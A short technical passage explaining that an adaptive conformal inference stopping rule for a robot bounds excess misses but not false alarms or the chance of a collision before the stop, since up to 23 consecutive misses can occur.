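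The robot runs ordinary ACI until it stops, so the bound on excess misses holds for any data. The rule has no general limit on false alarms. The episode calculation also needs a bound on the chance of harm before the stop, which the bound on misses doesn't provide. If five misses in a row are enough for a collision, the robot could still hit someone, because ACI can miss 23 times in a row before this rule stops the robot.
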